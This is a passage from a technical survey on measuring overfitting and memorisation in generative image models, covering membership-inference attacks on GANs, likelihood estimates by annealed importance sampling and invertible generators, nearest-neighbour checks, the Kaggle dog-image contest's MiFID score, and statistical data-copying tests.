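Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, used the recovery error to guess whether an image was in the training set. An attacker computes the error for each candidate image and classifies those below a threshold as training images. This resembles the LOGAN attack on the discriminator, but needs only the generator, the network developers normally release.

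They considered attackers with different levels of access. An attacker who has the generator's weights can search with gradients, as in latent recovery. One who can only collect samples takes whichever of 20,000 generated images is nearest to the target. For the gradient search on faces, the error combined the difference in pixels, the difference in an image classifier's features, and a small penalty on codes of unusual length, which discourages the extraordinary codes that Sánchez-Martín and colleagues found.

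The table gives results for GANs trained on 64 by 64 pixel images of celebrity faces. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random training image has a lower error than a random held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| GAN and attack | 256 images | 1,024 images | 2,048 images | 4,096 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, gradient search | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
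| PGGAN, samples only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| WGAN-GP, gradient search | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| WGAN-GP, samples only | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

These results fill much of the gap in the earlier comparison. Pure GANs trained on small sets behave very differently on training and held-out images, and the difference shrinks as the set grows, as it did for GLO. However, Chen and colleagues left out DCGAN at the small sizes because its training was unstable, and they don't give FIDs for the GANs trained on few images, so those GANs may have been too poor for Webster and colleagues to count as successfully trained.

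With up to about 1,000 images, collecting samples worked as well as searching with gradients. The generators must therefore have come much closer to training images than to held-out ones during ordinary sampling, not only for codes found by searching.

A score of 0.55 is nearly useless for deciding whether one photograph was in the training set, but it can still be evidence of overfitting. With 1,000 images of each kind, chance typically moves the score by only about 0.013. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* similarly argues for testing sets of records together, for example when a regulator is checking whether a company trained on a particular dataset. That 2019 paper also found GANs less vulnerable to its attacks than variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders that keep their codes close to a standard distribution so that one can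 sample from them.

### Correcting for difficult images

Some photographs are hard for any generator to reproduce, so a training image can have a higher error than a held-out one. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference generator on separate data and subtracting its error from the target generator's. Suppose a training photograph with a complicated background has an error of 0.05 with the target generator and 0.07 with the reference, while a plain held-out portrait has an error of 0.03 with both. Judged by raw error, the portrait would be mistaken for the training image. After the correction, the training photograph has the lower error, at −0.02 compared with 0 for the portrait.

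On GANs trained on 20,000 faces, the correction raised the score of the gradient search from 0.59 to 0.68 for the PGGAN and left it at 0.55 for a DCGAN. For VAEGAN, which combines a variational autoencoder with a discriminator, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.76. The corrected score for a variational autoencoder without a discriminator was 0.94. With training sets of the same size, these results support the view that reconstruction losses encourage memorisation. VAEGAN also had by far the worst FID of the GANs, 53.1 against 14.9 for the PGGAN, so its higher score doesn't simply reflect better images.

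In the pure GANs, the discriminator still leaked more about the training data than the generator did. The LOGAN attack scored 0.91 on the PGGAN's discriminator, compared with 0.68 for searching its generator. The corrected search also worked on hospital records, scoring 0.85 on a WGAN-GP trained on 2,048 patients and 0.59 on one trained on 8,192.

Chen and colleagues tried to protect the PGGAN by limiting each image's influence on the discriminator's updates and adding noise. The corrected score fell from 0.68 to 0.59, while FID rose slightly, from 14.9 to 15.6, and training took ten times as long. Stronger noise spoiled the images, so they used noise far too weak to provide a meaningful mathematical guarantee of privacy.

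### Recognisable people without copied photographs

The corrected results for 20,000 faces come from an easier version of the task, in which each person's photographs are either all in the training set or all outside it. When Chen and colleagues selected photographs at random instead, the uncorrected score for the PGGAN fell from 0.59 to 0.54. If the same people appear in both sets, a generator that has learned their faces may reproduce their held-out photographs nearly as well as their training ones, so the recovery gap can be small.

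Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested for this directly in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*. They trained a face classifier on photographs of several thousand candidate people, about a fifth or less of whom also appeared, in different photographs, in the GAN's training set. They then generated twice as many faces as there were candidates, assigned each face to the candidate it most resembled, and picked the candidates who came up most often.

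The attack worked well when the GAN had trained on few people, but was nearly reduced to guessing as the number approached 880. Training on many people didn't protect those who appeared unusually often, however. In another test, the training set contained 40,000 photographs of 2,000 people, plus a smaller group with many more photographs each. The attack could still identify members of the smaller group, although the generated faces often differed in pose, expression or lighting from any training photograph.

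## Estimating the likelihood a GAN gives to training and held-out data

Latent recovery shows whether a generator can produce an image, but not how often it would. A likelihood depends on both, and tracking it on training and held-out data would provide the curves that reveal overfitting in other models. Researchers have estimated GAN likelihoods by adding noise to the generator's output or by building an invertible generator. With both methods, GANs gave training and held-out images similar likelihoods, but this is weaker evidence against overfitting than it seems.

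### Why a GAN has no usable density

For continuous data, a likelihood is a probability density, the probability per unit of volume around an image. A typical generator's outputs lie on a thin surface like the one Arjovsky and Bottou described, which has no volume, so the density is infinite on the surface and zero everywhere else. Almost every real image is at least slightly off the surface, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity however good the generator is.

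Adding random noise to every pixel spreads the probability around the surface. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the density becomes

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(z)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,G(z),\,\sigma^2 I)\,dz$$

The Gaussian factor is large for codes whose image G(z) is close to x. The log-likelihood is now finite, but it depends heavily on σ. For example, suppose a generator turns a code z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into the two-pixel image (z, z). The table gives log-likelihoods in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, for an image this generator can make and one it can't.

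| σ | Image (2, 2) | Image (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.72 | −4.72 |
| 0.1 | −1.87 | −101.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | −9,999.58 |

### Annealed importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate the integral is to draw many codes and average the Gaussian factor. This average is a kernel density estimate, or Parzen window estimate, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to evaluate the first GANs. It works badly for images because very few random codes produce something close to a particular photograph, and those few contribute nearly the whole integral.

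In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) used annealed importance sampling (AIS) instead. It moves gradually from random codes to codes that suit the image x:

1. Draw a code z at random, and set a weight w to 1 and an exponent β to 0.
2. Raise β slightly, and multiply w by the Gaussian factor raised to the power of that increase.
3. Move z a little using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random sampling method that follows gradients back through the generator. The moves favour codes with a high value of p(z) times the Gaussian factor to the power β.
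4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The expected value of the final weight is exactly p_σ(x). Wu and colleagues used 10,000 values of β and averaged 16 runs per image. Latent recovery also uses gradients to search for a latent code, but it keeps only the best match, while AIS accounts for how much of the code space produces images near x.

The logarithm of the averaged weight tends to underestimate the log-likelihood. For an image the generator made, running the procedure in reverse from the known code gives an estimate that tends to be too high. The two estimates differed by about 10 nats for the larger of Wu and colleagues' two GANs and by 0.6 to 1.5 nats for their other five networks. This check works only on generated images, and real ones could be harder to estimate.

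### The same decoder trained three ways

Wu and colleagues trained one network design on MNIST digits as the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), as the generator of a GAN, and as a generative moment matching network (GMMN), which learns to match statistics of the data without a discriminator. They used codes of 50 numbers and, in a smaller network, 10. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats for 1,000 training and 1,000 test digits.

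| Model and code length | Training | Test | Difference | Test, kernel density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 | 1,298.8 ± 0.9 | 991.4 ± 6.5 | 307 | 351 |
| GAN, 50 | 648.3 ± 21.1 | 627.3 ± 8.8 | 21 | 300 |
| GMMN, 50 | 607.3 ± 1.5 | 593.5 ± 8.6 | 14 | 277 |
| VAE, 10 | 791.0 ± 0.8 | 705.4 ± 7.4 | 86 | 409 |
| GAN, 10 | 346.6 ± 4.3 | 328.8 ± 5.5 | 18 | 260 |
| GMMN, 10 | 358.9 ± 6.5 | 346.7 ± 5.9 | 12 | 263 |

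The larger GAN's training and held-out likelihoods differ by 21 nats, which is within the error, and their curves stayed nearly identical throughout training. The larger VAE overfitted far more, but it still gave test digits a higher likelihood than the GAN gave its training digits.

A model that fits badly has less opportunity to overfit, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smaller VAE fitted test digits only moderately better than the larger GAN, yet its gap was four times as large. The smaller GAN's gap of 18 nats exceeds its error, but a separate comparison with validation digits gave a gap of only about 2 nats.

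AIS can also separate overfitting in a VAE's encoder from overfitting in its decoder. The usual estimate of a VAE's likelihood relies on the encoder. For held-out digits, that estimate began to fall after 200 epochs while the AIS estimate held steady, so the encoder was apparently overfitting more than the decoder. Creswell and Bharath warned about encoder overfitting when they recommended searching for codes directly.

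Wu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the GAN's poor fit. Of 100 samples from the larger GAN, 37 were ones and only one was a two. But generating a digit ten times too rarely lowers its log-likelihood by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the VAE scored 364 nats higher than the GAN on test digits. Choosing the best σ for each image separately raised the GAN's score by only 79 to 91 nats. The more likely cause is missing variety within each digit. When they used AIS to find codes for particular digits, the GANs couldn't reproduce some of those digits, including some from the training set. The smaller GAN turned many training twos into other digits, so it can't have memorised the whole training set. It could still have memorised a few digits, which would hardly change an average over 1,000.

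The kernel density estimates hide most of these differences and rank the larger VAE below the smaller one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) had already advised against such estimates in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. On MNIST, samples from a simple clustering model scored 313 nats by this method, compared with 243 for real digits. Some papers still use the method, including *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025).

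### Reconstruction and frequency in one number

In *Improved BiGAN training with marginal likelihood equalization*, Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019) object that the noisy likelihood mixes how closely the generator can match an image with how often it produces that match. The choice of σ determines which matters more. They add that no value of σ is right if the mismatch comes from faults in the generator rather than noise in the images.

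They therefore measure the reconstruction error separately and then estimate how likely the generator is to produce the reconstruction. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, Sánchez-Martín and colleagues found similar distributions of this likelihood for training and test images. But among 20 of these images, the most likely was at least 10¹⁵⁴ times as likely as the least. A ratio that large requires only a factor of 4 in each of the code's 256 dimensions. Images with simple textures and large uniform backgrounds had the highest likelihoods.

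A single AIS run can also cover a range of noise levels, which avoids having to choose one σ, because raising the Gaussian factor to the power β is equivalent, up to a constant, to dividing its variance by β. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) uses this to plot how much information about the code is needed to reproduce an image to within a given error. Different types of GAN with the same code length had almost identical curves. In GANs, a longer code allowed more accurate reconstructions without making the rough ones worse, whereas in VAEs it made the rough ones worse.

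### An invertible generator

The second approach needs no added noise. If the code has as many numbers as the image, and one can undo every step of the generator, each image has exactly one code. The density is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the generator stretches volume around z. For example, if z is a single number, G(z) = 2z spreads the probability over twice the length and so halves the density.

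In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained the same invertible network architecture, a real NVP, by maximum likelihood and separately as a WGAN with weight clipping, using 32 by 32 pixel images of celebrity faces. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image divided by its number of pixel values (3,072 here). Lower is better, and a model that treats every image as equally likely scores 8. They added uniform noise to the whole-number pixel values of the real images, because otherwise a model could score arbitrarily well by putting narrow spikes of probability density on the whole numbers.

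Their largest generator scored 4.27 on validation images when trained by maximum likelihood, slightly worse than on training images. The WGAN versions produced more coherent faces, but they scored worse than the uniform model's 8 and kept getting worse during training. The WGANs' training and validation curves overlapped. All 19,867 validation images had low likelihoods, so a few outliers don't explain the poor scores. The largest WGAN generator scored −1.12 on its own samples. The score can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

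This generator had concentrated its probability almost onto a surface, although its architecture didn't require it to. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in some direction generated images have a standard deviation of 0.001 while real ones have 0.01. A typical real image is then ten of the generator's standard deviations from the centre, which lowers its log-likelihood by 50 nats for that direction alone. Danihelka and colleagues examined how the generator stretches space and found that it flattens many directions.

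Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) found the same pattern in *Flow-GAN*, using a gradient penalty instead of clipping. On CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood gave a test score of 3.54 bits and an Inception Score of 2.92, while adversarial training gave 8.53 bits and an Inception Score of 5.76. During adversarial training, likelihoods for training and validation images got worse together, even after the WGAN loss had levelled off. They also built a baseline that only memorises the training set, with a small Gaussian around each image. When the Gaussians had a suitable width, this baseline beat the adversarial generator on both held-out likelihood and Inception Score. A poor held-out likelihood is therefore not in itself a sign of memorisation.

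These generators have exact likelihoods, so Grover and colleagues could check AIS estimates against those values. The table gives log-likelihoods on MNIST in nats (higher is better).

| Training | Exact | AIS | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3,288 | 2,584 | 167 |
| Adversarial | −26,350 | 2,916 | 3 |
| Both combined | 3,122 | 2,703 | 206 |

AIS ranked the adversarial generator first, although its exact likelihood was by far the worst. Grover and colleagues conclude that AIS can be a poor approximation, but AIS estimates the likelihood under a different distribution, one with added noise. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would remove nearly all of the 50-nat penalty. The exact likelihood matters for lossless compression, which must reproduce every pixel value. The noisy version may well be more useful for comparing how images look.

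### An independent critic

Danihelka and colleagues also measured overfitting with a second critic, whose gradients never reached the generator. They trained it like an ordinary WGAN critic, but on validation images, and then used it to score training and test images, neither of which it had trained on. If the generator hasn't overfitted, and the training and test images come from the same distribution, the two sets should have equal average scores.

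Under both maximum likelihood and adversarial training, the score gap between training and generated images was much smaller than the gap between test and generated images, so both kinds of generator had overfitted by this measure. The gap was also slightly smaller for test images than for validation images, which suggests that the critic had overfitted a little too, but this can't explain the difference between training and test images. If the split wasn't random, a difference between the training and test photographs could explain it. The result agrees with a later experiment by Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, who used separate critics for training and held-out images and also found overfitting in a GAN.

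The WGAN's likelihood curves can overlap even if the critic is right, because the exact likelihood measures distance relative to the generator's own spread, while a critic with a limited slope measures it in pixel units. In the flattened direction above, a distance of 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats but can change the score of a critic with slope 1 by at most 0.01. In a direction that changes many pixels at once, and along which generated images vary by 1, a distance of 0.3 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.045 nats but can change the critic's score by 0.3.

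The flattened directions greatly lower the likelihood of both training and held-out images. This can hide a real difference between the two sets, especially on the logarithmic scale that Danihelka and colleagues used for their plot. Overlapping exact likelihoods are therefore weak evidence that a GAN hasn't overfitted. The small gaps that Wu and colleagues found are stronger evidence, because their added noise keeps the flattened directions from dominating the likelihood, but the gaps come from small networks trained on digits.

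### Likelihood and sample quality

Even an accurate likelihood curve can be a poor guide to how the samples look. Theis and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of a good model p and a bad one q, which might produce only white noise:

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$$

A model that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99% has a log-likelihood at most 4.61 nats per image lower than the good model's. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Two models can differ by thousands of nats on this dataset.

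The reverse is also possible. A table of stored training images produces perfect samples, but it has a very poor likelihood on held-out images.

Theis and colleagues also consider a mixture in which q reproduces training images. The samples then look real 99% of the time, and the held-out likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. If a good model began to copy its training set 99% of the time, the held-out curve would hardly change. The likelihood of the training images would rise sharply if the copies were nearly exact, so both curves are needed to detect the copying.

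Real models show milder forms of this mismatch. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell the samples of two GANs apart by eye, although the models' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that diffusion models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs.

### Likelihoods of larger GANs

Friedman and Weiss (2024) applied AIS to much larger GANs in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*. They used 500 steps and four runs per image to save computation, after checking that the estimates had mostly settled by then. The table gives some of their test scores in bits per dimension (lower is better), along with published scores for two diffusion models, DDPM++ and VDM.

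| Model | Dataset | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10 | 7.27 | 1.88 |
| BigGAN with DiffAugment | CIFAR-10 | 6.68 | 8.7 |
| DDPM++ | CIFAR-10 | 2.99 | 2.92 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 7.29 | 1.94 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 7.59 | 8.54 |
| VDM | ImageNet | 3.40 | – |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has the best FID of the three models and the worst likelihood. But the GANs' scores depend heavily on the noise variance, which Friedman and Weiss set to the average squared reconstruction error on training images. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, this was 0.018. The likelihood of an image can't exceed the Gaussian factor for its best code, so if test images have the same average error, the best possible score is

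$$8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \times 0.018) \approx 7.15$$

The measured score was 7.27. For BigGAN, with a variance of 0.008, the limit is 6.56 and the measured score was 6.68. The CIFAR-10 scores therefore mainly reflect how badly the GANs reconstruct real images, and contain little information about how often they produce similar ones. Sánchez-Martín and colleagues objected to mixing these two quantities.

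A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers and to single-colour images than to heron photographs it hadn't trained on. In general, likelihoods were higher for images with large flat areas. Friedman and Weiss note that earlier work had found likelihood-trained models also giving higher likelihoods to unrelated images, so this isn't unique to GANs. A high likelihood for one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the photograph was in the training set.

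Their results do count against large-scale copying. Reconstruction errors were about ten times higher for training images than for the GANs' own samples, and the closest match to a training photograph of a bird was usually a realistic picture of a different bird. Training images also had average likelihoods outside the normal range for sets of 50 generated images. A generator that mostly copied its training photographs should reproduce them as accurately as its other samples and give them similar likelihoods. Subtler overfitting remains possible because the tests didn't compare training images with held-out photographs of the same kind, only with generated and unrelated images.

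## Testing generated samples for copies

Many GAN papers include a figure showing generated images next to their nearest neighbours in the training set. If the pairs look different, researchers usually conclude that the generator hasn't memorised its data. These checks need only samples, so they are easier to run than latent recovery or a likelihood estimate. The simplest checks miss much of the copying, and some of the more careful ones give false positives.

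### The nearest-neighbour figure

These figures usually measure closeness by pixel distance, which can change greatly when an image shifts slightly. For example, shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels, (0, 1, 0, 1), by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0). The squared distance between the two rows is 4, the largest possible, while a uniform grey row of 0.5s is at a squared distance of only 1 from either. A search for the shifted row's nearest neighbour would therefore return the grey row before the original.

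Theis and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by cutting a 28 by 28 window from the top left corner of every training image, then moving the window diagonally by one to four pixels. In their examples, the images looked almost the same after the shift, but two pixels were enough to change their nearest neighbour. This becomes more likely as the training set grows. Flipping an image causes the same problem. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, pixel distance was surprisingly good at finding faces in a similar pose, but it failed when a photograph was flipped. A generator that stored shifted or flipped copies of its training images would pass the nearest-neighbour check.

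Theis and colleagues suggest using a perceptual distance and showing several neighbours per image. This helps detect shifted copies, but a figure still contains only a handful of samples. If a generator copies 1% of the time, a figure with 20 samples has an 82% chance of containing no copy. A generator can also overfit by producing only a small fraction of all plausible images, none of them close to a training image. No measure of distance to the training images would reveal that problem.

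### Why FID rewards copying

FID compares the mean and covariance of two sets of features, so it doesn't measure whether any generated image is new. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) illustrates this with a kernel density estimate, which generates a sample by picking a training point at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the samples get closer to exact copies of training points. Yet on a two-dimensional toy dataset, the Fréchet distance to the training set was practically the same for every σ below the value with the best held-out likelihood.

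The reason is that the noise leaves the mean unchanged and adds σ² to the variance in every direction. With λᵢ for the variance of the training data along its i-th principal direction, the distance for a large sample is

$$\sum_i \left(\sqrt{\lambda_i + \sigma^2} - \sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2$$

For λ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, a direction contributes about 0.0001. Removing the noise improves the score by only that amount and makes every generated sample a copy.

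Comparing FID on training and held-out images isn't a reliable test for copying, because a stored set of real photographs has nearly the same statistics as any other set from the same source. In the latent recovery experiments, this comparison missed even GLO's memorisation of small training sets.

### The dog-picture competition

Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe what happened when money depended on such a score. They ran a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which 924 teams trained models on 20,579 photographs of dogs. Each submission had nine hours on one GPU and had to produce 10,000 pictures. The organisers expected people to copy, so they multiplied FID by a penalty and called the result the memorisation-informed FID, or MiFID:

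$$\text{MiFID} = m \cdot \text{FID}, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1/(s+\epsilon) & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The memorisation distance s is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest training image, where distance is one minus the absolute cosine similarity of their features from an image classifier. If the threshold τ is 0.2, a submission with s = 0.1 has its FID multiplied by about ten, while the FID of a submission with s = 0.21 is unchanged.

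A cutoff like this gives people a reason to alter their copies just enough to avoid detection. Some participants ran the training photographs through an autoencoder, whose slight compression helped them avoid the penalty. The organisers therefore also read the code of the 1,000 best submissions and set τ only after the contest had closed. For the final ranking they replaced Inception with another classifier, NASNet, because it separated copied from legitimate submissions more cleanly.

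The most elaborate cheat was a "memorisation GAN". The participant first trained the discriminator on training images alone, until it could do little except recognise them. They then froze it and trained the generator against it, with one fixed code per training image. This method deliberately produces an overfitted discriminator and repeated codes, conditions that ordinary training only sometimes approaches. Its images had FIDs among the best in the contest, and the organisers banned the method only after a long debate.

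Copying submissions had the lowest FIDs overall. Among the 500 legitimate models, FID and memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, and Bai, Raffel and Lin conclude that unintentional memorisation is serious and common. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because a better generator makes pictures that are closer to real dogs in general, including dogs it never trained on. They also note that the correlation remained high among the top 100 models, where people can barely see differences in quality. That is more suggestive of memorisation, but the distance is still measured only to training images, and without held-out images for comparison we can't tell how small a distance would indicate copying.

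### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues supply the missing comparison. Their test uses three sets: the training set, n held-out examples and m generated ones. It works as follows:

1. For every held-out and every generated example, find the distance to its nearest training example.
2. Sort all n + m distances and number them from the smallest, 1, to the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated examples, and call the sum R.
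4. Calculate U = R − m(m + 1)/2, which equals the number of pairs in which the generated example is farther from the training set than the held-out one.
5. Convert U to a standard score:

$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

For example, suppose three generated images have distances 1, 2 and 4, and three held-out images have distances 3, 5 and 6. The generated images have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so R = 7 and U = 7 − 6 = 1. In only one of the nine pairs is the generated image the farther one. The expected number is 4.5, and Z_U is −1.5. (Real uses need more than 20 examples of each kind for the normal approximation.)

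The null hypothesis is that a generated sample and a held-out example are equally likely to be the one farther from the training set. If so, Z_U approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Meehan and colleagues interpret a strongly negative Z_U as copying and a strongly positive Z_U as underfitting, meaning that the generated samples are too far from the training set.

One overall score can hide copying if the generator copies in one region and underfits in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by clustering the training set, compute Z_U in each cell, and combine the scores into an average called C_T, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out data. A variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits scored −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another.

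Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because positive and negative cells still cancel, as do copied and poor samples within a cell. In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) showed that the framework can miss blatant memorisation for this reason. They built generators that mix copies with badly fitting samples around two crescent-shaped clusters. At the smaller settings of their mixing parameter, the older test failed even when they took its score from the most suspicious cell. Their replacement examines the neighbourhood of each training example separately and estimates the rate of copying instead of computing a significance score.

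Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners) and found C_T well below zero for each. They interpreted this as too much probability near the training photographs. With only 50 held-out photographs per class, they could use just three cells. The two copied cells they illustrate have scores of −1.46 and −1.00, and neither would be remarkable alone. They also varied BigGAN's truncation threshold, which trades variety for quality by redrawing any latent value beyond it. C_T stayed well below zero until the threshold was almost at its maximum.

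The result of a copying test depends on the held-out set as well as the generator. CIFAR-10's official test set contains near-duplicates of training images, which make held-out distances small and copying harder to detect. In their experiments on memorisation rejection, Bai and colleagues therefore used CIFAR10.1, a newer test set whose makers had inspected each image's ten nearest neighbours and removed near-duplicates. All three of their GANs had negative scores. But removing near-duplicates can also make a generator appear to copy when it doesn't. If near-duplicates occur naturally in the source data, a perfect generator would sometimes produce them too, while the test set would contain none.

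### A generator that never saw the data

Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object more fundamentally in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that samples can be closer to the training set than held-out data are, even when the training set had no influence on the samples. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional standard normal distribution. Their "models" then sampled 500 points from normal distributions of various widths, without using the training points. Another model copied a fifth of its samples from the training set and added a little noise.

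| Model | Mean distance to training set, generated / held-out | Z_U | Relabelling test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, no copying | 1.77 / 2.14 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, no copying | 2.18 / 2.14 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation 1.3, no copying | 2.69 / 2.14 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 / 2.14 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The first model has by far the most negative Z_U, although it can't have copied anything. Its samples cluster near the centre, where they are closer to every real point, whether training or held-out. The data-copying test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, because the model differs from the data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the difference comes from copying.

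Truncation also concentrates BigGAN's samples, so it could lower C_T by itself. The score moved back towards zero when there was almost no truncation left.

The relabelling test in the last column avoids the problem by changing what the score is compared with:

1. Choose a statistic that is larger when samples resemble the training set more than the held-out set. In the table it is the share of samples whose nearest real point is a training point.
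2. Pool the training and held-out points, which must be equal in number.
3. Split the pool at random into a new "training" half and a new "held-out" half, and recompute the statistic. Do this B times.
4. Count the number k of random splits that score at least as high as the true one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B).

If the generator is not biased toward the particular images it trained on, the true labels are equivalent to one more random split, and the chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any sample size, provided the held-out images were chosen at random from the same source as the training images. The concentrated model passes because its samples are as close to the held-out points as to the training points. The copier scores higher with the true labels than with any of the 1,999 random splits, so its p-value is 1/2,000, the lowest possible.

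### Leaning towards the training set and reproducing it

Majhi and Bagchi then tested 29 generators trained on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images: 16 diffusion models, seven GANs and six variational autoencoders. They drew 500 samples from each and counted a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. Four diffusion models, trained on 100 to 500 images, produced copies in at least a fifth of their samples. Another made 24 copies, and Majhi and Bagchi set it aside as a borderline case. The other 24 generators made almost no copies, and the GANs and autoencoders among them made none.

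All the statistics tested detected the four copiers, but they differed on the other 24. Z_U flagged ten of them when judged against a normal distribution, as Meehan and colleagues intended. With relabelling, it still flagged five, and the share of samples nearest to a training point flagged seven, where chance would explain about one.

The relabelling test was correct in most of these cases. A generator can overfit without memorising, so that its samples are slightly closer on average to training images than to held-out ones, but none is a copy. A test for copying alone has to ignore everything beyond the distance at which copies occur. The simplest version counts the samples within that distance of a training image and subtracts the number within the same distance of a held-out image. It flagged none of the 24.

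Majhi and Bagchi recommend a more elaborate version. They draw a ball of the same radius around every sample and every real image, then compute the Euler characteristic of the area where the two sets of balls overlap. This equals the number of separate overlapping regions when those regions have no holes. Summing it over radii up to the copying distance measures reproduction, and summing it over all radii measures general closeness. This version was no more specific than the simple count, but it depended less on the exact cutoff.

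The appendix reports results for the GANs and the autoencoders separately, using CIFAR-10's official test set as held-out data. The table shows how many of these models had a p-value below 0.05 under relabelling.

| Statistic | GANs (of 7) | Autoencoders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples nearest to a training image | 1 | 2 |
| Z_U | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap at all distances | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap at copying distance | 0 | 0 |

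One GAN, trained on 50 images, accounts for the first two entries in its column and one of the two cases in the third. Its samples were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one 83.6% of the time, yet none of the 500 was a copy. The p-value for that share was 0.011. It would have been far smaller if the samples had been spread over many real images, because a share that high would then have been almost impossible by chance. A few real images were therefore probably the nearest neighbours of most samples. Even if no GAN's samples leaned towards the training images, the smallest of seven p-values would be that low about 7% of the time, so the evidence of leaning among the GANs is weak.

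The result of C_T can depend heavily on the held-out set. It flagged two of the GANs, even under relabelling, when the held-out images came from CIFAR-10's official test set, but neither when they were unused images from the training split, which satisfy the random-split condition by design.

The lack of copies is a firmer result, but it has limits. Zero copies in 500 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The copying criterion uses pixel distance, so it would miss a flipped photograph. The generators were also small, with 1.2 million weights. Majhi and Bagchi attribute the result to the training objective, because a diffusion model's ideal output is its training set, whereas a GAN only has to match a distribution. That explanation is too strong, since an ideal discriminator also rewards exact copies. Feng, Guo and colleagues found near-exact copies from BigGAN and StyleGAN2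 trained on small sets.

Restricting the statistic to copying distance also made rare copies easier to detect. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from a diffusion model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy training images. With ten replacements, the simple count and the overlap measure both detected the copies in all five repetitions. The broader nearest-neighbour share needed about 50 replacements.

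Relabelling also showed that Z_U is not centred on zero for many generators. Its average over random relabellings ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to +14.8 for one GAN. In pixel space, the diffusion samples were closer to all real images than real images are to each other, and the GAN's samples were farther away. A GAN with an offset of +14.8 could copy a fair number of images and still have a positive score, which counts as underfitting in the original test.

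### The same samples under different distances

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied Z_U to models that generate three-dimensional objects. To choose a distance, they took 133 generated shapes from models that copied heavily, looked up the nearest training shape under each of seven distances, and judged by eye whether each lookup had found the copied original. An old method that compares silhouettes from ten viewpoints performed best.

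The choice of distance had a large effect. For one diffusion model, Z_U was −5.60 with the silhouette distance, +2.49 with features from a network designed to detect copied images, and +15.70 with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The first score would indicate memorisation and the last severe underfitting. A distance's scores therefore mean little until it has been checked on known copies. Relabelling can't replace that check, because it makes the p-value valid for any distance, even one that can't detect copies.

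Pu and colleagues also tracked a model during training. The Fréchet distance to the test shapes levelled off after about 200,000 steps, while the distance to the training shapes kept falling, as did Z_U. Choosing a checkpoint by its distance to the training shapes would have led to more memorisation and no better test score.

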